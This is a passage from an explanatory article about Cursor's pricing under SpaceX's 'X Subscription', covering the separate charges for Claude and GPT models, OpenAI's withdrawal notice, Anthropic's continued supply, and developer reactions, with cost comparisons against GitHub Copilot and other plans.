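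These developers are invented, but their usage is realistic. In February 2026, Cursor wrote that people who used its agent every day typically consumed $60 to $100 of usage a month, and those running several agents or automations often consumed more than $200. Those figures covered all models together. If a daily user on Pro spent the whole amount on Claude, a monthly bill of $60 to $100 would rise to $90 to $130.

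### What subscribers get in return

The formula includes only money, but the new plan also offers things the old ones did not. The most important of these for programmers is the larger usage pool, since SpaceXSI promised at least twice as much coding usage of its own models.

It is hard to say how much that is, because Cursor has never published the size of the Cursor Models pool. SpaceXSI also did not say whether it was comparing the new plan with the pool before or after it doubled in July 2026. It more likely meant the doubled pool, since the legacy plans included it on launch day.

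The blog post *Cursor Pro and SuperGrok usage comparison* reports an X user's estimate that Cursor Pro allows about 716 million tokens of Grok 4.5 a month and SuperGrok about 988 million. The lowest rate for any Cursor model is $0.20 per million tokens, for cached input. Even at that rate, 716 million tokens would cost $143. If the estimate is roughly correct, doubling the pool would easily cover the $45 of extra Grok usage in the third example.

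Premium's allowance may have more than doubled. Staff said in the summer that Cursor generally positioned the old Ultra as about 20 times Pro, but they declined to give a multiple for the Cursor Models pool. The new Ultra has 12.5 times the usage of Premium. If the old 20-to-1 ratio applied to that pool, SpaceXSI would have to give Premium at least 3.2 times as much as Pro to double Ultra's allowance.

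One catch is that the Grok apps draw on the same pool. By the blog's figures, someone with both Cursor Pro and SuperGrok could use about 1.7 billion tokens a month. Twice the Cursor Pro allowance is about 1.43 billion, so a person who fully used both subscriptions might get fewer tokens on Premium, although they would pay $30 instead of $50.

The other catch is that the new pool refreshes weekly, while a legacy subscriber can use a whole month's pool in a few days. If the doubled monthly pool is divided evenly by week, each week provides about 46% of the old monthly amount. That suits people who code every day, but someone who does most of their programming in one week each month could run out sooner than before.

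Premium also includes the Grok and X features described earlier. Someone who was paying for both Cursor Pro and SuperGrok saves $20 a month on the plan price. That saving shrinks as they use Claude, and disappears if they were using the full $20 allowance. Someone who also had X Premium+ saves $60, which Claude usage can reduce to no less than $40. The occasional Claude user in the first example, who had only Cursor, would need to get $22.72 a month of value from the extra features to break even.

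### Keeping a legacy plan

Existing subscribers can avoid the increase by doing nothing, since Cursor lets them keep their legacy plans. For both Claude users in the examples, staying on the legacy plan is the cheapest way to continue using Claude in Cursor.

It is less clear how long the offer will last. Before the launch, a customer considering paying for a year of Pro asked whether Cursor might later reduce the allowance for its own models. In *Will 2x first party be removed?*, staff said they had no plans to reduce it but could not guarantee that subscription terms would stay the same for a full year. They said Cursor would consider refunds case by case. A monthly subscription is therefore safer for anyone who would leave if the Other Models pool disappeared.

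Someone who switches from a legacy plan may also be unable to return to it, because Cursor no longer sells these plans to new customers.

Cursor has followed that policy with the 500-request plan. In *Discussion*, staff said that subscribers permanently lose the plan if they upgrade to Pro+ or Ultra, switch between monthly and annual billing through the new checkout, or cancel and resubscribe. Staff would not promise that subscribers who simply renew would always keep it.

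That plan has also become less useful for Claude. According to staff in *Question about future model access for the 500 request-based plan*, the 500 requests do not cover new frontier models, the most capable ones. Subscribers can use those only in Max Mode, a setting with a larger context window, for which Cursor charges the API price plus 20%. A Fable 5.2 session that costs $6.36 on Premium would cost $7.63 in Max Mode. Subscribers who are happy with the older models have little reason to switch, but if a subscriber pays $20 for the old plan and gets no Max Mode usage from the 500 requests, Premium becomes cheaper once their use of frontier models exceeds $50 a month at list price.

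### Using an own API key

Individuals pay the same for Claude whether they use their own API key or prepaid credit. With their own key, the occasional Claude user would pay $30 to SpaceXSI and $12.72 to Anthropic, for the same total of $42.72.

With their own key, developers can use the same Anthropic account in other programs and don't have to keep a separate balance with Cursor, but the key doesn't save them the cost of Premium. It normally makes sense for a legacy Pro subscriber to use up the included $20 first, because requests made with their own key don't draw on it. After that, the key and on-demand usage cost the same.

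When customers complained in July 2025, one asked what advantage Cursor had over connecting directly to the model makers, since it charged the same prices. At the time, Pro subscribers got their whole fee back in usage they could spend on Claude. A Premium subscriber who works only with Claude now pays $30 a month for the editor, its features, and a pool of Grok usage they don't need.

### Paying for Claude Code or Codex alongside Cursor

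A developer can instead use Claude models in Anthropic's own coding agent and GPT models in OpenAI's. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Claude Pro, Max and Ultra subscriptions. OpenAI includes Codex in ChatGPT Pro, which costs $100, $200 or $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. These subscriptions have a flat fee and a usage allowance, much like the arrangement Cursor no longer offers new customers for other companies' models.

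In July 2025, Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Code plans followed the same pattern as Cursor's at the time, with the $200 monthly plan offering 20 times the usage of the $20 plan. If those prices still hold, the occasional user could combine a $20 Claude subscription with Cursor's $8 Plus plan for $28. That is almost $15 less than Premium with prepaid credit, but $8 more than keeping Pro. Plus has the fixed model settings described earlier, so the combination works best for someone who needs Cursor only for simple jobs.

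The heavy user could save much more. Premium and a $200 Claude subscription would cost $230 together, compared with $538.80 for Premium and prepaid credit, if the subscription's limits allow 80 long sessions a month (168 million tokens in this example). A developer could try this for a month before giving up a legacy Ultra plan, because $308.80 for everything in one editor may still be the better deal if the limits are too low.

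The disadvantage is that the developer has to work with two agents, each with its own settings and history, and can no longer switch a task from Grok to Claude in the same menu. Willison also thought that most professional engineers could justify one $200 subscription but not two, and that they would be less likely to try the alternatives once they had picked one. Under the new pricing, a developer who has to choose one is better off subscribing to the company whose models they use most.

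### Who should switch

The X Subscription is a good deal for people who already pay for Cursor and at least one of the other products but rarely use Claude or GPT. It also suits developers who regularly spend more than about $30 a month on Grok or Composer after using up the Pro plan's pool. Pro+ and Ultra subscribers who use little of any model can save by switching to Premium, although they could save a similar amount by switching to a cheaper legacy plan if Cursor still lets them.

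Pro subscribers who want only a code editor should keep their current plan. Most people who use a large part of their Other Models pool should too, especially those on the old Ultra plan. New customers don't have that option. Those who mainly want Claude should compare the cost of Premium and prepaid credit with an Anthropic subscription before they sign up.

Team administrators can do the same calculation for each seat. A Teams seat cost $40 a month in February 2026, and a Premium seat on The X Subscription costs $30. At those prices, the team saves $10 on a member who uses only Cursor models and pays more for a member who was using over $10 of included third-party models. The new plan allows different tiers within one team but keeps a single balance for Claude and GPT, so a few heavy Claude users can cancel out the savings on everyone else.

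Before switching, subscribers should check several months of usage on the Spending tab, which lists both pools and any on-demand charges. The Other Models total may include Grok usage that spilled over, so T should count only requests to Claude, GPT and other third-party models. If their billing settings show a switching offer, subscribers should also work out the cost without it, since the offer will end and the allowance probably won't come back.

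## Will Claude and OpenAI models stay available in Cursor?

Claude will probably stay in Cursor for now, since Anthropic publicly promised to keep supplying it after SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying its models and proposed a cutoff date of 12 November. Cursor still listed GPT models later in November, but it is unclear whether customers could still use them.

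### OpenAI's notice to SpaceX

OpenAI's contract with Cursor lets OpenAI cancel after a change of control, meaning a sale of Cursor to a new owner. OpenAI said in its post that this right lasts only for a limited time. It therefore couldn't spend a year watching how SpaceX behaved before deciding whether to cancel.

OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed. The proposed cutoff is 76 days after the announcement and exactly 90 days after the acquisition closed, so the contract may set a 90-day limit, although OpenAI didn't say so. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

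OpenAI said it made the decision because it distrusted Elon Musk's companies. It said Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. It also said Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service, which are similar to xAI's own. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), xAI violated the terms by using outputs from OpenAI's models to train Grok. This technique, known as distillation, can transfer some of a model's abilities to another model without access to the original's weights or training data.

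Cursor would be a good place to collect material for distillation because its agents produce many OpenAI outputs for writing, debugging and reviewing code. IDC argued that these outputs could be valuable for training Grok. Cursor describes Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as "jointly trained" with SpaceX's AI unit, so the company receiving OpenAI's outputs was also helping to build a competing model. This creates a risk of misuse, but IDC noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

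OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. IDC argued that the withdrawal strengthens Codex, because Cursor was one of the best alternatives for coding with OpenAI's models. Developers who want an agent built around those models now have more reason to choose Codex.

It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered. OpenAI still encourages developers to use its models in Cursor through their own API keys, so its outputs would continue to appear in an editor that SpaceX owns. That seems odd if distillation was the main worry. But when customers use their own keys, OpenAI has a direct contract with each of them, which IDC thought could make it easier to trace misuse and enforce the terms.

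### How Truell and Musk replied

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, wrote on X that he was sorry to see OpenAI's announcement. Business Today (2026) reported that Cursor was talking to OpenAI to try to resolve the dispute. Truell played down the damage, saying OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

That figure is a share of requests, not customers. If every Cursor customer sent one request in twenty to GPT, OpenAI would have 5% of the requests even though all of Cursor's customers used its models.

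Token volume also doesn't measure revenue. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's product head, made this point in his reply to Truell and asked him to show his math, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026). Citing WIRED, Shopifreaks wrote that Cursor was among OpenAI's five biggest customers at the start of 2026, and that OpenAI had valued the partnership at more than $1 billion in annualized revenue by the spring.

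Both sides could be right. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's more expensive models in Cursor, costs eight times as much as Composer 2.5 for ordinary input and output tokens. If Sol handled 5% of those tokens and Composer handled the rest, Sol would account for about 30% of the cost at list prices. The two figures also come from different times. Cursor had released Grok 4.6 by the time Truell gave his, and some developers may have switched to it from GPT models.

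Musk wrote on X that he "couldn't care less". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cancels Cursor Partnership Citing Distrust of Elon Musk* reported that he also called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, untrustworthy, and accused them of stealing a nonprofit. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015. He sued it in 2024 over its restructuring, lost, and has said he will appeal. Given that history, his reply is weak evidence of the contract's value to SpaceX. IDC thought he was understating the contract's importance.

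### What happened on 12 November?

It is unclear whether OpenAI cut off Cursor's access on the proposed date. Around the end of August, OpenAI wrote in its help page *Using OpenAI models in Cursor* that the two companies had not yet confirmed a date and that Cursor might end access sooner. The talks Truell mentioned could have produced an extension or a new agreement.

Cursor continued to advertise OpenAI's models:

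- On 12 November itself, Cursor's *Available models* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Claude Opus, for complex tasks.
- On 23 November, Cursor still listed prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and for many older GPT models.
- On 27 November, Cursor still named OpenAI among the companies whose models it supported.

None of this shows that a customer who selected GPT got an answer, because Cursor may not have updated the pages. The price list of 23 November, for example, still mentioned a promotional price for Sol that was due to end two days earlier.

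The list does suggest that OpenAI kept to its decision about new models. OpenAI has since released Astra in its GPT-6 series, but Cursor listed no GPT-6 model on 23 November. Even if the older models still work, developers who want OpenAI's best model have to get it some other way.

Developers on Premium or above can run a short test to check whether the older models are still available. They should first turn off any OpenAI key they have added, or the request may go through their own account. They can then select GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and ask a one-line question, which should cost less than a cent. If they get a reply, Cursor still has access to at least that model.

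A failed test is harder to interpret because Cursor hides some models in regions where their makers don't offer them, and a team's administrator may have blocked the model.

Prepaid credit and a legacy plan's Other Models pool would still be usable after a cutoff, because both also cover other models. Someone who paid for a year of Premium mainly to use GPT would be worse off, because they would still have the subscription but not GPT.

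### What an own API key keeps working

OpenAI suggested three ways to continue using its models inside Cursor. None of them relies on OpenAI's contract with Cursor.

| Option | Who charges for the model | What the developer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Own OpenAI API key | OpenAI, at API prices | Cursor's chat and agent on the developer's own machine |
| Codex extension | OpenAI, through a ChatGPT subscription or an API account | OpenAI's own agent, in a panel inside Cursor |
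| AI gateway, such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure | The gateway provider | Cursor's chat and agent on the developer's own machine, with models and settings that vary by provider |

An own key comes closest to the old arrangement, for subscribers whose plan allows one. But it covers only local work in the desktop app. According to OpenAI, it doesn't work with these features:

- **Tab**, which suggests code as the developer types.
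- **Auto**.
- **Cloud Agents**, which work on a remote server.
- **Automations**, which also rely on models that Cursor supplies.
- **Cursor's command-line program**, and the API and SDK (software development kit) with which developers build Cursor into their own programs.

The limit has little effect on Tab, which runs on models that Cursor supplies. Developers can keep using it with or without a key.

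Cloud Agents are a bigger loss for anyone who relies on GPT, because they can't use a developer's own key. Suppose a developer spends the afternoon fixing a payment bug with GPT and their own key, then wants the agent to finish the tests overnight with the laptop closed. The job would have to move to a Cloud Agent. If Cursor has lost access to GPT, the developer has to switch to Grok, Claude or another model halfway through, or leave the laptop running.

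Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Popular AI (2026) similarly wrote in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access routed through Cursor. It advised developers to make sure their prompts, project rules and tests would still be useful with a different model or program.

Customers' own API keys have also been unreliable with some GPT models. In 2025, a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor is sending Response API requests to Chat Completion API* explained that the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex models returned an error because they accepted requests at only one of OpenAI's API addresses, and Cursor sent requests made with customers' own keys to another. In July 2026, a customer reported in *This model does not support custom API* that the GPT-5.6 models also failed with their own key, and that no GPT model seemed to work once the key was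 in place.

Cursor may have fixed these problems since then. OpenAI's instructions, written several weeks after the second report, describe using your own key as a normal way to access its models and don't mention the errors. It's still safer for developers to test the exact model they need before relying on a key. The workaround in 2025 was to turn the key off and use Cursor's built-in access, which won't work if OpenAI has ended that access.

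Gateways have the same limits as a developer's own keys and are a little harder to set up. The developer may have to replace OpenAI's web address in Cursor's settings with the gateway's, which affects every GPT model in the menu. In the forum thread *GPT-5.6 models do not work*, a customer couldn't use GPT-5.6, although Grok, Claude and Gemini worked normally. The reply traced the problem to the web address, which was sending all GPT requests to another company's service, where they were rejected. A gateway makes most sense for a business that already buys its models through one.

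The Codex extension avoids these problems because it doesn't use Cursor's model menu, so it should also work on the Free and Plus plans. IDC noted that OpenAI designs Codex, including how it plans tasks and uses tools, to get the most out of OpenAI's own models, so GPT may also perform better in Codex. The drawback is that the developer is using Codex in a Cursor window, while Cursor's agent, Tab and Cloud Agents keep their own models and settings.

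For most individual developers who depend on GPT and already pay for ChatGPT, the extension is the easiest option to try first. Using a personal API key is better for someone who wants to keep Cursor's agent and is willing to pay by the token.

### Why Anthropic has kept supplying Claude

Anthropic, by contrast, said it would continue to increase the computing power it used to support Claude in Cursor. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, wrote this on X after OpenAI's announcement. He also said Cursor had been a trusted partner since Claude Sonnet 3.5.

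Brown's post states a clear intent, but it gives no end date and doesn't mention the contract. Customers don't know whether Anthropic has a right to cancel like OpenAI's, or whether any such right has already expired.

New Claude models have continued to arrive. In early September, IDC named Claude Opus 5 among the models Grok had to compete with. By 23 November, Cursor was listing its successor, Opus 5.5, at a lower price. OpenAI's newest model on the same list was still from the GPT-5.6 series.

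When customers use Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic stores what the agent sends and receives so that it can look for harmful use, but it doesn't train on this data. Enterprise customers, and teams and individuals who have turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, have to approve the storage before they can use these models. If a request to Fable triggers a security guardrail, Claude Opus answers instead. If a developer can't get an answer from Fable, the cause may be the storage approval or Privacy Mode setting rather than Anthropic having withdrawn the model.

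### The Windsurf precedent

Anthropic has restricted a code editor's access to Claude before. It limited Windsurf's access in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy the AI code editor, though the sale later fell through. By contrast, Claude stayed available in Cursor after SpaceX, also a competitor, completed its purchase of the editor.

IDC attributed the difference to Anthropic's use of computing capacity from SpaceX, which it called a plausible reason for Anthropic to preserve the relationship. Access to that capacity may matter more to Anthropic than the harm it expects from competition with Cursor and Grok. The State of AI, a commentary site, wrote that Anthropic would be enforcing its terms against "its own landlord" if it cut Cursor off.

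The argument is reasonable but hard to test, because it depends on how much of Anthropic's capacity comes from SpaceX and how quickly Anthropic could replace it, and IDC gave no figures for either. Anthropic has not named computing power as its reason. Brown did mention it, but he was talking about the capacity Anthropic would use to serve Cursor's customers.

There are other possible reasons. Cursor brings Anthropic sales, and OpenAI's departure could bring more if developers who used GPT switch to Claude. Anthropic may also have decided that SpaceX was a less dangerous owner for Cursor than OpenAI would have been for Windsurf. OpenAI was already a leading competitor when it was trying to buy Windsurf, while IDC wrote that Grok 4.6 still lacked the reputation and track record of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among developers.

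That could change. IDC also thought developers were underestimating Grok 4.6 and it had gained meaningful adoption in Cursor. If Grok becomes a serious competitor to Claude, Anthropic will have more reason to worry about supplying Grok's owner. The risk of distillation applies to Claude's outputs as much as to GPT's. Anthropic might also find enough computing power elsewhere, which would weaken the reason IDC gave for Anthropic to stay.

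SpaceX has reasons to keep Anthropic too. IDC expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic without OpenAI, and Cursor's routing rules show one way this could happen. Cursor Router, which chooses models for some team customers, requires Grok 4.6. Cursor says routing gets worse if an administrator blocks either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5, and Router stops working if the administrator blocks both. If Cursor lost GPT-5.5 and then Opus 5, it would have to find replacements or change the rule.

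Losing Claude would probably affect developers much as losing GPT would. Developers who use their own Anthropic API key should still have Claude in Cursor's local agent, but the key wouldn't cover Cloud Agents or Auto. Claude Code would be the fallback for Claude, as Codex would be for GPT. Anyone who subscribes to Cursor mainly for Claude can limit the risk by paying monthly and keeping only a small credit balance.

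## How did developers and their trade press react?

The first news reports about The X Subscription led with the bundle and its price, so readers could easily miss the separate charge for Claude and GPT. Developers had already been complaining about Cursor's prices for more than a year, often because their allowances ran out so quickly. Those complaints were about the old pricing, so they don't show what developers think of the new plan.

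### How the press presented the launch

SpaceXSI disclosed the charge in two short sentences of its launch post, at the end of a paragraph about the shared Grok allowance, and left it out of the table comparing the plans. The company promised in bold type that each comparable new tier gives more usage per dollar than the plan it replaces, which may be true for Grok but isn't for Claude.

SpaceXSI also wrote that the bundle costs roughly what a comparable plan for just one of its products used to cost. The claim is weakest for people who only wanted the code editor, since Cursor Pro was cheaper than Premium.

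News sites mostly repeated the company's framing in their headlines and summaries. Engadget's *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription* (Moon, 2026) summarized the plan as access to four products. GadgetBond's *The X Subscription bundles Grok, Cursor, and X Premium into one plan* (2026) emphasized the range of prices, from free to $200 a month. Kanchwala highlighted the $90 comparison, though she attributed it to the company. The three-point summary at the top of *The X Subscription* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, came a little closer to the issue by mentioning that limits on AI usage vary by tier, but it didn't mention that some models cost extra.

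*SpaceX放大招* (2026), a short report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, covers the price and main features of each paid tier but doesn't mention the separate charge. Its readers would have learned that the $8 Plus plan includes Cursor, but not that using Claude there requires both Premium and a separate payment.

IT之家 also reported on 13 October that Ultra includes 20 times as much usage as Plus. The version of SpaceXSI's post online in November lists 50 times. At 20 times, Ultra would have cost $10 for each Plus-sized allowance, making it the most expensive tier per unit of usage. IT之家 may have made a mistake, or SpaceXSI may have raised the allowance after the launch. The current pricing page is a more reliable source for comparing tiers than the first news reports.

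On 15 October, Smith covered the plan for DevOps.com, a site for people who build and run software. Under a headline that began "One Bill", he wrote that SpaceX wants a customer's coding tool, chatbot and social media account to be a single line item. That description fits developers who use only Grok and Composer, but those who also use Claude get at least two invoices, because top-ups are separate from the monthly fee. A team with its own Anthropic key can get three: one for the seats, one for the credit that covers the Cursor Token Rate, and one from Anthropic. The seat fee is predictable, so a manager needs to watch the other invoices.

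### Complaints in the weeks before the launch

Five days before SpaceXSI announced the plan, TokenPlans, a site that tracks AI subscriptions, published a collection of developers' comments, mostly from Reddit. *The allowance wall* (2026) covers 14 discussion threads the site had logged since late September. The most common complaint was about allowances set in dollars and spent at API prices on expensive models. Cursor's legacy plans worked this way for Claude and GPT.

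One subscriber to Cursor's old $200 Ultra plan asked Claude Opus 5.5 to reorder some web screens and write tests. The subscriber said this one small task used "roughly 21% of my monthly quota, which is absurd". If the quota was still $400, the task cost about $84, the same as 25 of the afternoon sessions with Opus 5.5 priced earlier. That is a lot for a small job, so the agent may have worked much longer than the subscriber realized, perhaps with several subagents, or the quota may have been smaller than $400.

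Under The X Subscription, a developer with a $20 balance and Auto Top-up off would lose at most about $20 on a job like that, but the agent would stop roughly a quarter of the way through. With Auto Top-up on and no monthly limit, the developer could pay the full $84 for a minor change.

Another Cursor subscriber, on the $20 plan, warned people not to buy it: "You'll run out of your month's allotment in half a day." This is believable for someone who runs several agents at once on the most expensive models, but the allotment would have lasted much longer for someone who used Claude Sonnet 5 for one job at a time.

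It's unclear whether complaints like these will become more or less common under the new plan. Users no longer have a Claude allowance to run out of, and a balance in dollars is easier to understand than a percentage of a quota. But they now see a charge for every Claude request, including the small ones that an allowance used to cover.

TokenPlans warned that its collection is not a survey. It keeps at most two quotes for each provider or plan, replaces older quotes with newer ones, and describes the people it quotes as the loudest voices rather than the average ones. People are also more likely to post when something goes wrong. The collection is good evidence that some customers had these problems, but it can't show how many did.

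### Developers said the same about other tools

Many of the complaints were about Cursor's competitors. In "Cancelled my sub today", the thread TokenPlans used as its source, a GitHub Copilot subscriber said that two answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum thinking had used up a whole monthly allowance and cost almost $8 more. Another Copilot customer, whose plan came with 7,000 credits, thought realistic use would take ten times as many.

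Google had similar trouble with its AI Ultra plan, which also offers Claude. In *AI Ultra Plan Quota Limits Killed After Latest Update*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a subscriber reported that asking Claude to copy a file, query a database and rename some settings had used 20% of the quota in three requests. The subscriber had paid more than ten times the price of the Pro plan and expected at least ten times the usage. They had reached the limit in an earlier session and switched to Google's own Gemini to finish the work.

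Cursor's customers may well do the same with Grok when their credit runs out. Whether they mind will depend largely on how well Grok performs.

Subscriptions that include only the company's own models also draw complaints. TokenPlans quoted a customer of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, who said half the weekly plan was gone after "1b", presumably a billion tokens. Other Z.ai customers complained that a model had become slower or was no longer reliable enough to work on its own. The X Subscription also has a weekly allowance for its owner's models, so its subscribers could run into both problems.

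The friendlier comments were mostly about cheap plans and subsidized usage. One Reddit user recommended "6 luna" on a $20 plan and "6.1 sol" on a $100 or $200 plan because the usage was heavily subsidized. The names match OpenAI's GPT-6 models. A developer who can get subsidized GPT usage directly from OpenAI has little reason to pay list prices through Cursor.

### Confusion about what was included

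Some Cursor customers couldn't tell which models were using up which allowance. In *Is Grok 4.5 included in the Free Auto tier?*, a forum thread from before the launch, a customer asked whether Grok and Composer were using up the allowance for other companies' models. The customer's usage page showed a single "Included Usage" total of $34.60 for Grok 4.5, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5.

The reply was that Grok models had their own pool, while GPT-5.5 drew on a separate allowance of around $20. That was correct but left out the spillover described earlier, so heavy Grok use could still have used up some of the customer's Claude allowance.

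The X Subscription removes this confusion because it has only one pool. It adds another because subscribers see their remaining usage in Cursor but buy credit on the Grok website. Customers looking for help also have to check whether an answer applies to a legacy plan or the new one.

### Heavy users wanted a bulk discount

Subscribers to the old Ultra plan got their third-party allowance at half price but paid the full API price for anything beyond it. In *Buy a second Ultra plan account*, a customer who needed much more pointed out that a second subscription would halve the extra cost. The customer was advised to keep one account and pay for on-demand usage, as most heavy users did. They replied that this made no financial sense for someone who went far over the allowance, and urged Cursor's pricing team to reconsider. Another participant asked for bulk pricing so they could stop switching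 accounts whenever a subscription ended.

They had a point. A developer who used $800 of Claude a month and followed Cursor's advice to keep one Ultra account and add on-demand usage would have paid $600, compared with $400 for two Ultra accounts.

SpaceXSI resolved the inconsistency by removing the discount on third-party models. On the new plan, the same developer would pay $830 with Premium, and a second subscription would raise the bill without making Claude cheaper. Heavy Claude users got the opposite of what these customers had asked for.

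### Should developers pay by the token?

On 29 August, the day after OpenAI announced its withdrawal, Manton Reece argued in *More on Cursor* (2026) that charging by the token is untenable in the long run because developers can't easily predict what a new feature or a reorganization of their code will cost. Reece is a software developer who runs the blogging service Micro.blog and doesn't use Cursor himself.

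Reece proposed a flat-rate subscription that customers could use in any program. OpenAI already lets people use a $20 subscription in Apple's Xcode and in OpenClaw, an AI agent, so he thought it should probably work in Cursor too, even if it allowed less usage there than in Codex. The Codex extension partly allows this, but with OpenAI's agent instead of Cursor's.

Reece compared his idea to Netflix, which charges the same whether a customer watches two shows a week or twenty. He acknowledged that each extra use costs much more to provide with AI than with Netflix, but expected AI costs to keep falling. But as Reece noted, people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper. If a model's price halves and developers use it twice as much, a flat fee is no easier to offer.

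His complaint about predictability is stronger, and the Ultra subscriber's experience with a small task supports it. The X Subscription charges developers a flat fee for Grok and Composer but leaves them to estimate what Claude will cost. A developer might choose a Cursor model just to avoid that uncertainty, even when Claude would be worth the money.

### Will developers cancel?

Angry posts are a poor guide to a company's future. In *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*, a Cursor forum thread apparently from the summer of 2025, a customer said they were switching to Kiro, Amazon's code editor, and predicted that "This new pricing structure will be the death of Cursor." Nine people liked the post. Another customer had seen prompts cost as much as $2 and was considering leaving. Some of these customers may have left, but that did not stop SpaceX from agreeing to buy Cursor for $60 billion about a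 year later.

A third participant argued that people had subscribed to the 500-request plan to use the most capable and expensive models, and considered unlimited use of the smaller models a side benefit. SpaceXSI has nearly reversed this arrangement. People who still think of Cursor as a way to get Claude will probably be disappointed by the new plan, however much Grok usage it includes.

SpaceXSI has avoided one cause of the anger in 2025, surprise bills, by making new subscribers pay in advance. The customers with the most to lose don't have to switch, so there may be few cancellations even if developers dislike the separate charge. Potential customers may never sign up, and that wouldn't appear in the cancellation figures. A better measure would be how many Premium subscribers buy credit for Claude, and how many buy it again the following month.

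## What does the pricing say about SpaceXSI's plans for Cursor?

The pricing suggests that SpaceXSI wants most people using Cursor to choose Grok but will keep selling Claude to those who need it. The company hasn't explained the separate charge. It wrote in its launch post only that third-party models are "still available".

SpaceXSI may want to steer developers toward Grok by making it feel free and showing them a charge whenever they pick Claude. The pricing may also reflect costs, because SpaceXSI runs Grok on its own computers but has to pay Anthropic for every Claude request. The most charitable explanation is that SpaceXSI wants Cursor to keep offering many companies' models, and charging list prices lets it do so without taking a loss.

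SpaceXSI restricts Claude even where the customer pays the whole bill, so cost can't be its only motive. Openness can't be the main one either, because SpaceXSI doesn't make rival models easy to reach on every plan.

### What an allowance for Claude costs the seller

Unless Anthropic gave Cursor a discount, Cursor lost $200 a month before other costs on each subscriber who spent the old Ultra plan's whole allowance on Claude. If a Pro subscriber spent their whole allowance on Claude, Cursor had nothing left from their fee for servers or staff.

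Like many coding startups that depended on other companies' models, Cursor operated for a time at a negative gross margin, spending more to serve customers than they paid. Its sales still grew quickly, reaching $2 billion in annualized revenue in February 2026, and it forecast more than $6 billion by the end of the year.

PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) noted that the $60 billion purchase price was 30 times the February figure. If Cursor resells Claude for what Anthropic charges, extra Claude sales add revenue but almost no profit, so they barely help SpaceX earn back the $60 billion.

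Grok isn't free for SpaceX either. The company rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and it can't rent out a processor that is running Grok for a Cursor user. On SpaceX's earnings call on 4 August, Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told analysts that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year (SpaceX, 2026). Musk expected prices to rise because the supply of memory chips was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on the release of Grok 4.5 in July, noted that the company might have to choose between using its capacity for its own models and leasing it to others.

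New rental contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the segment's revenue rose to $7.56 billion in the third quarter. If Cursor meets its forecast, it will bring in about $1.5 billion a quarter, a fifth of the segment's third-quarter revenue.

Each hour of Grok usage in the weekly pool costs SpaceXSI money, but the company still promised at least twice the coding usage of the old plans. A company trying only to save money would probably have offered less.

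Cost is also a better explanation for a smaller Claude allowance than for none. An allowance limits how much the seller can lose. SpaceXSI could have included $10 of Claude usage in the $30 Premium plan and still kept $20 from a subscriber who used all of it. SpaceX could have afforded more, since it ended June with $100 billion in cash and marketable securities.

### The India plan

Cursor offered a plan without rivals' models before SpaceX owned the company. On 27 July 2026, it launched Cursor Start, an India-only plan costing ₹649 a month including tax, or about $7. The plan included Grok 4.5, Composer and Cloud Agents but not the Other Models pool, according to Tech Dev Notes.

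The India plan was Cursor's first local price. India was its third-largest market, with more than three million developers, three times as many as a year earlier. *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models* (Popa, 2026) argued that Cursor could charge so little because it wasn't renting the most expensive models. Simon Green, who runs Cursor's business in Asia-Pacific and Japan, said the plan was sustainable and not a loss leader (a product sold at a loss to attract customers).

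The prices support Green's view. Pro's allowance for third-party models was worth $20, almost three times what an Indian subscriber paid for the whole plan. Cursor gave other reasons for the launch, writing that its users in India had long asked for local pricing and a way to pay through UPI, the country's instant payment system.

The pricing may also have been meant to steer users toward Grok and Composer. Cursor's announcement mentioned students building their first projects. Students who learn with these models may keep using them when they have jobs and larger budgets, although Cursor didn't give this as a reason.

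In October, SpaceXSI offered a similar plan to the rest of the world. Cursor now describes Start as a legacy plan and names Plus, at $8, as the comparable tier. Like Start, Plus leaves out Claude and GPT. But Start includes Cloud Agents, which The X Subscription lists only for Premium and above, so Indian subscribers who rely on them are probably better off keeping Start.

The bigger change was at the top of the price range. In July, new customers who paid $20 a month got some Claude usage with their plan, but since October even those who pay $200 get none, which the tight budget of a $7 plan can't explain.

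### How GitHub and Google charge for Claude

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot also offers Claude and GPT and also charges by the token. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, Copilot converts the price of each request into credits worth one cent each.

But every paid Copilot plan includes credits worth more than its monthly fee. The table compares these plans with Cursor's, again using the older allowances for the legacy plans.

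| Plan | Price per month | Included usage that can pay for Claude | Usage per dollar of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | $10 | $15 | $1.50 |
| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | $70 | $1.79 |
| Copilot Max | $100 | $200 | $2.00 |
| Cursor Pro (legacy) | $20 | $20 | $1.00 |
| Cursor Pro+ (legacy) | $60 | $70 | $1.17 |
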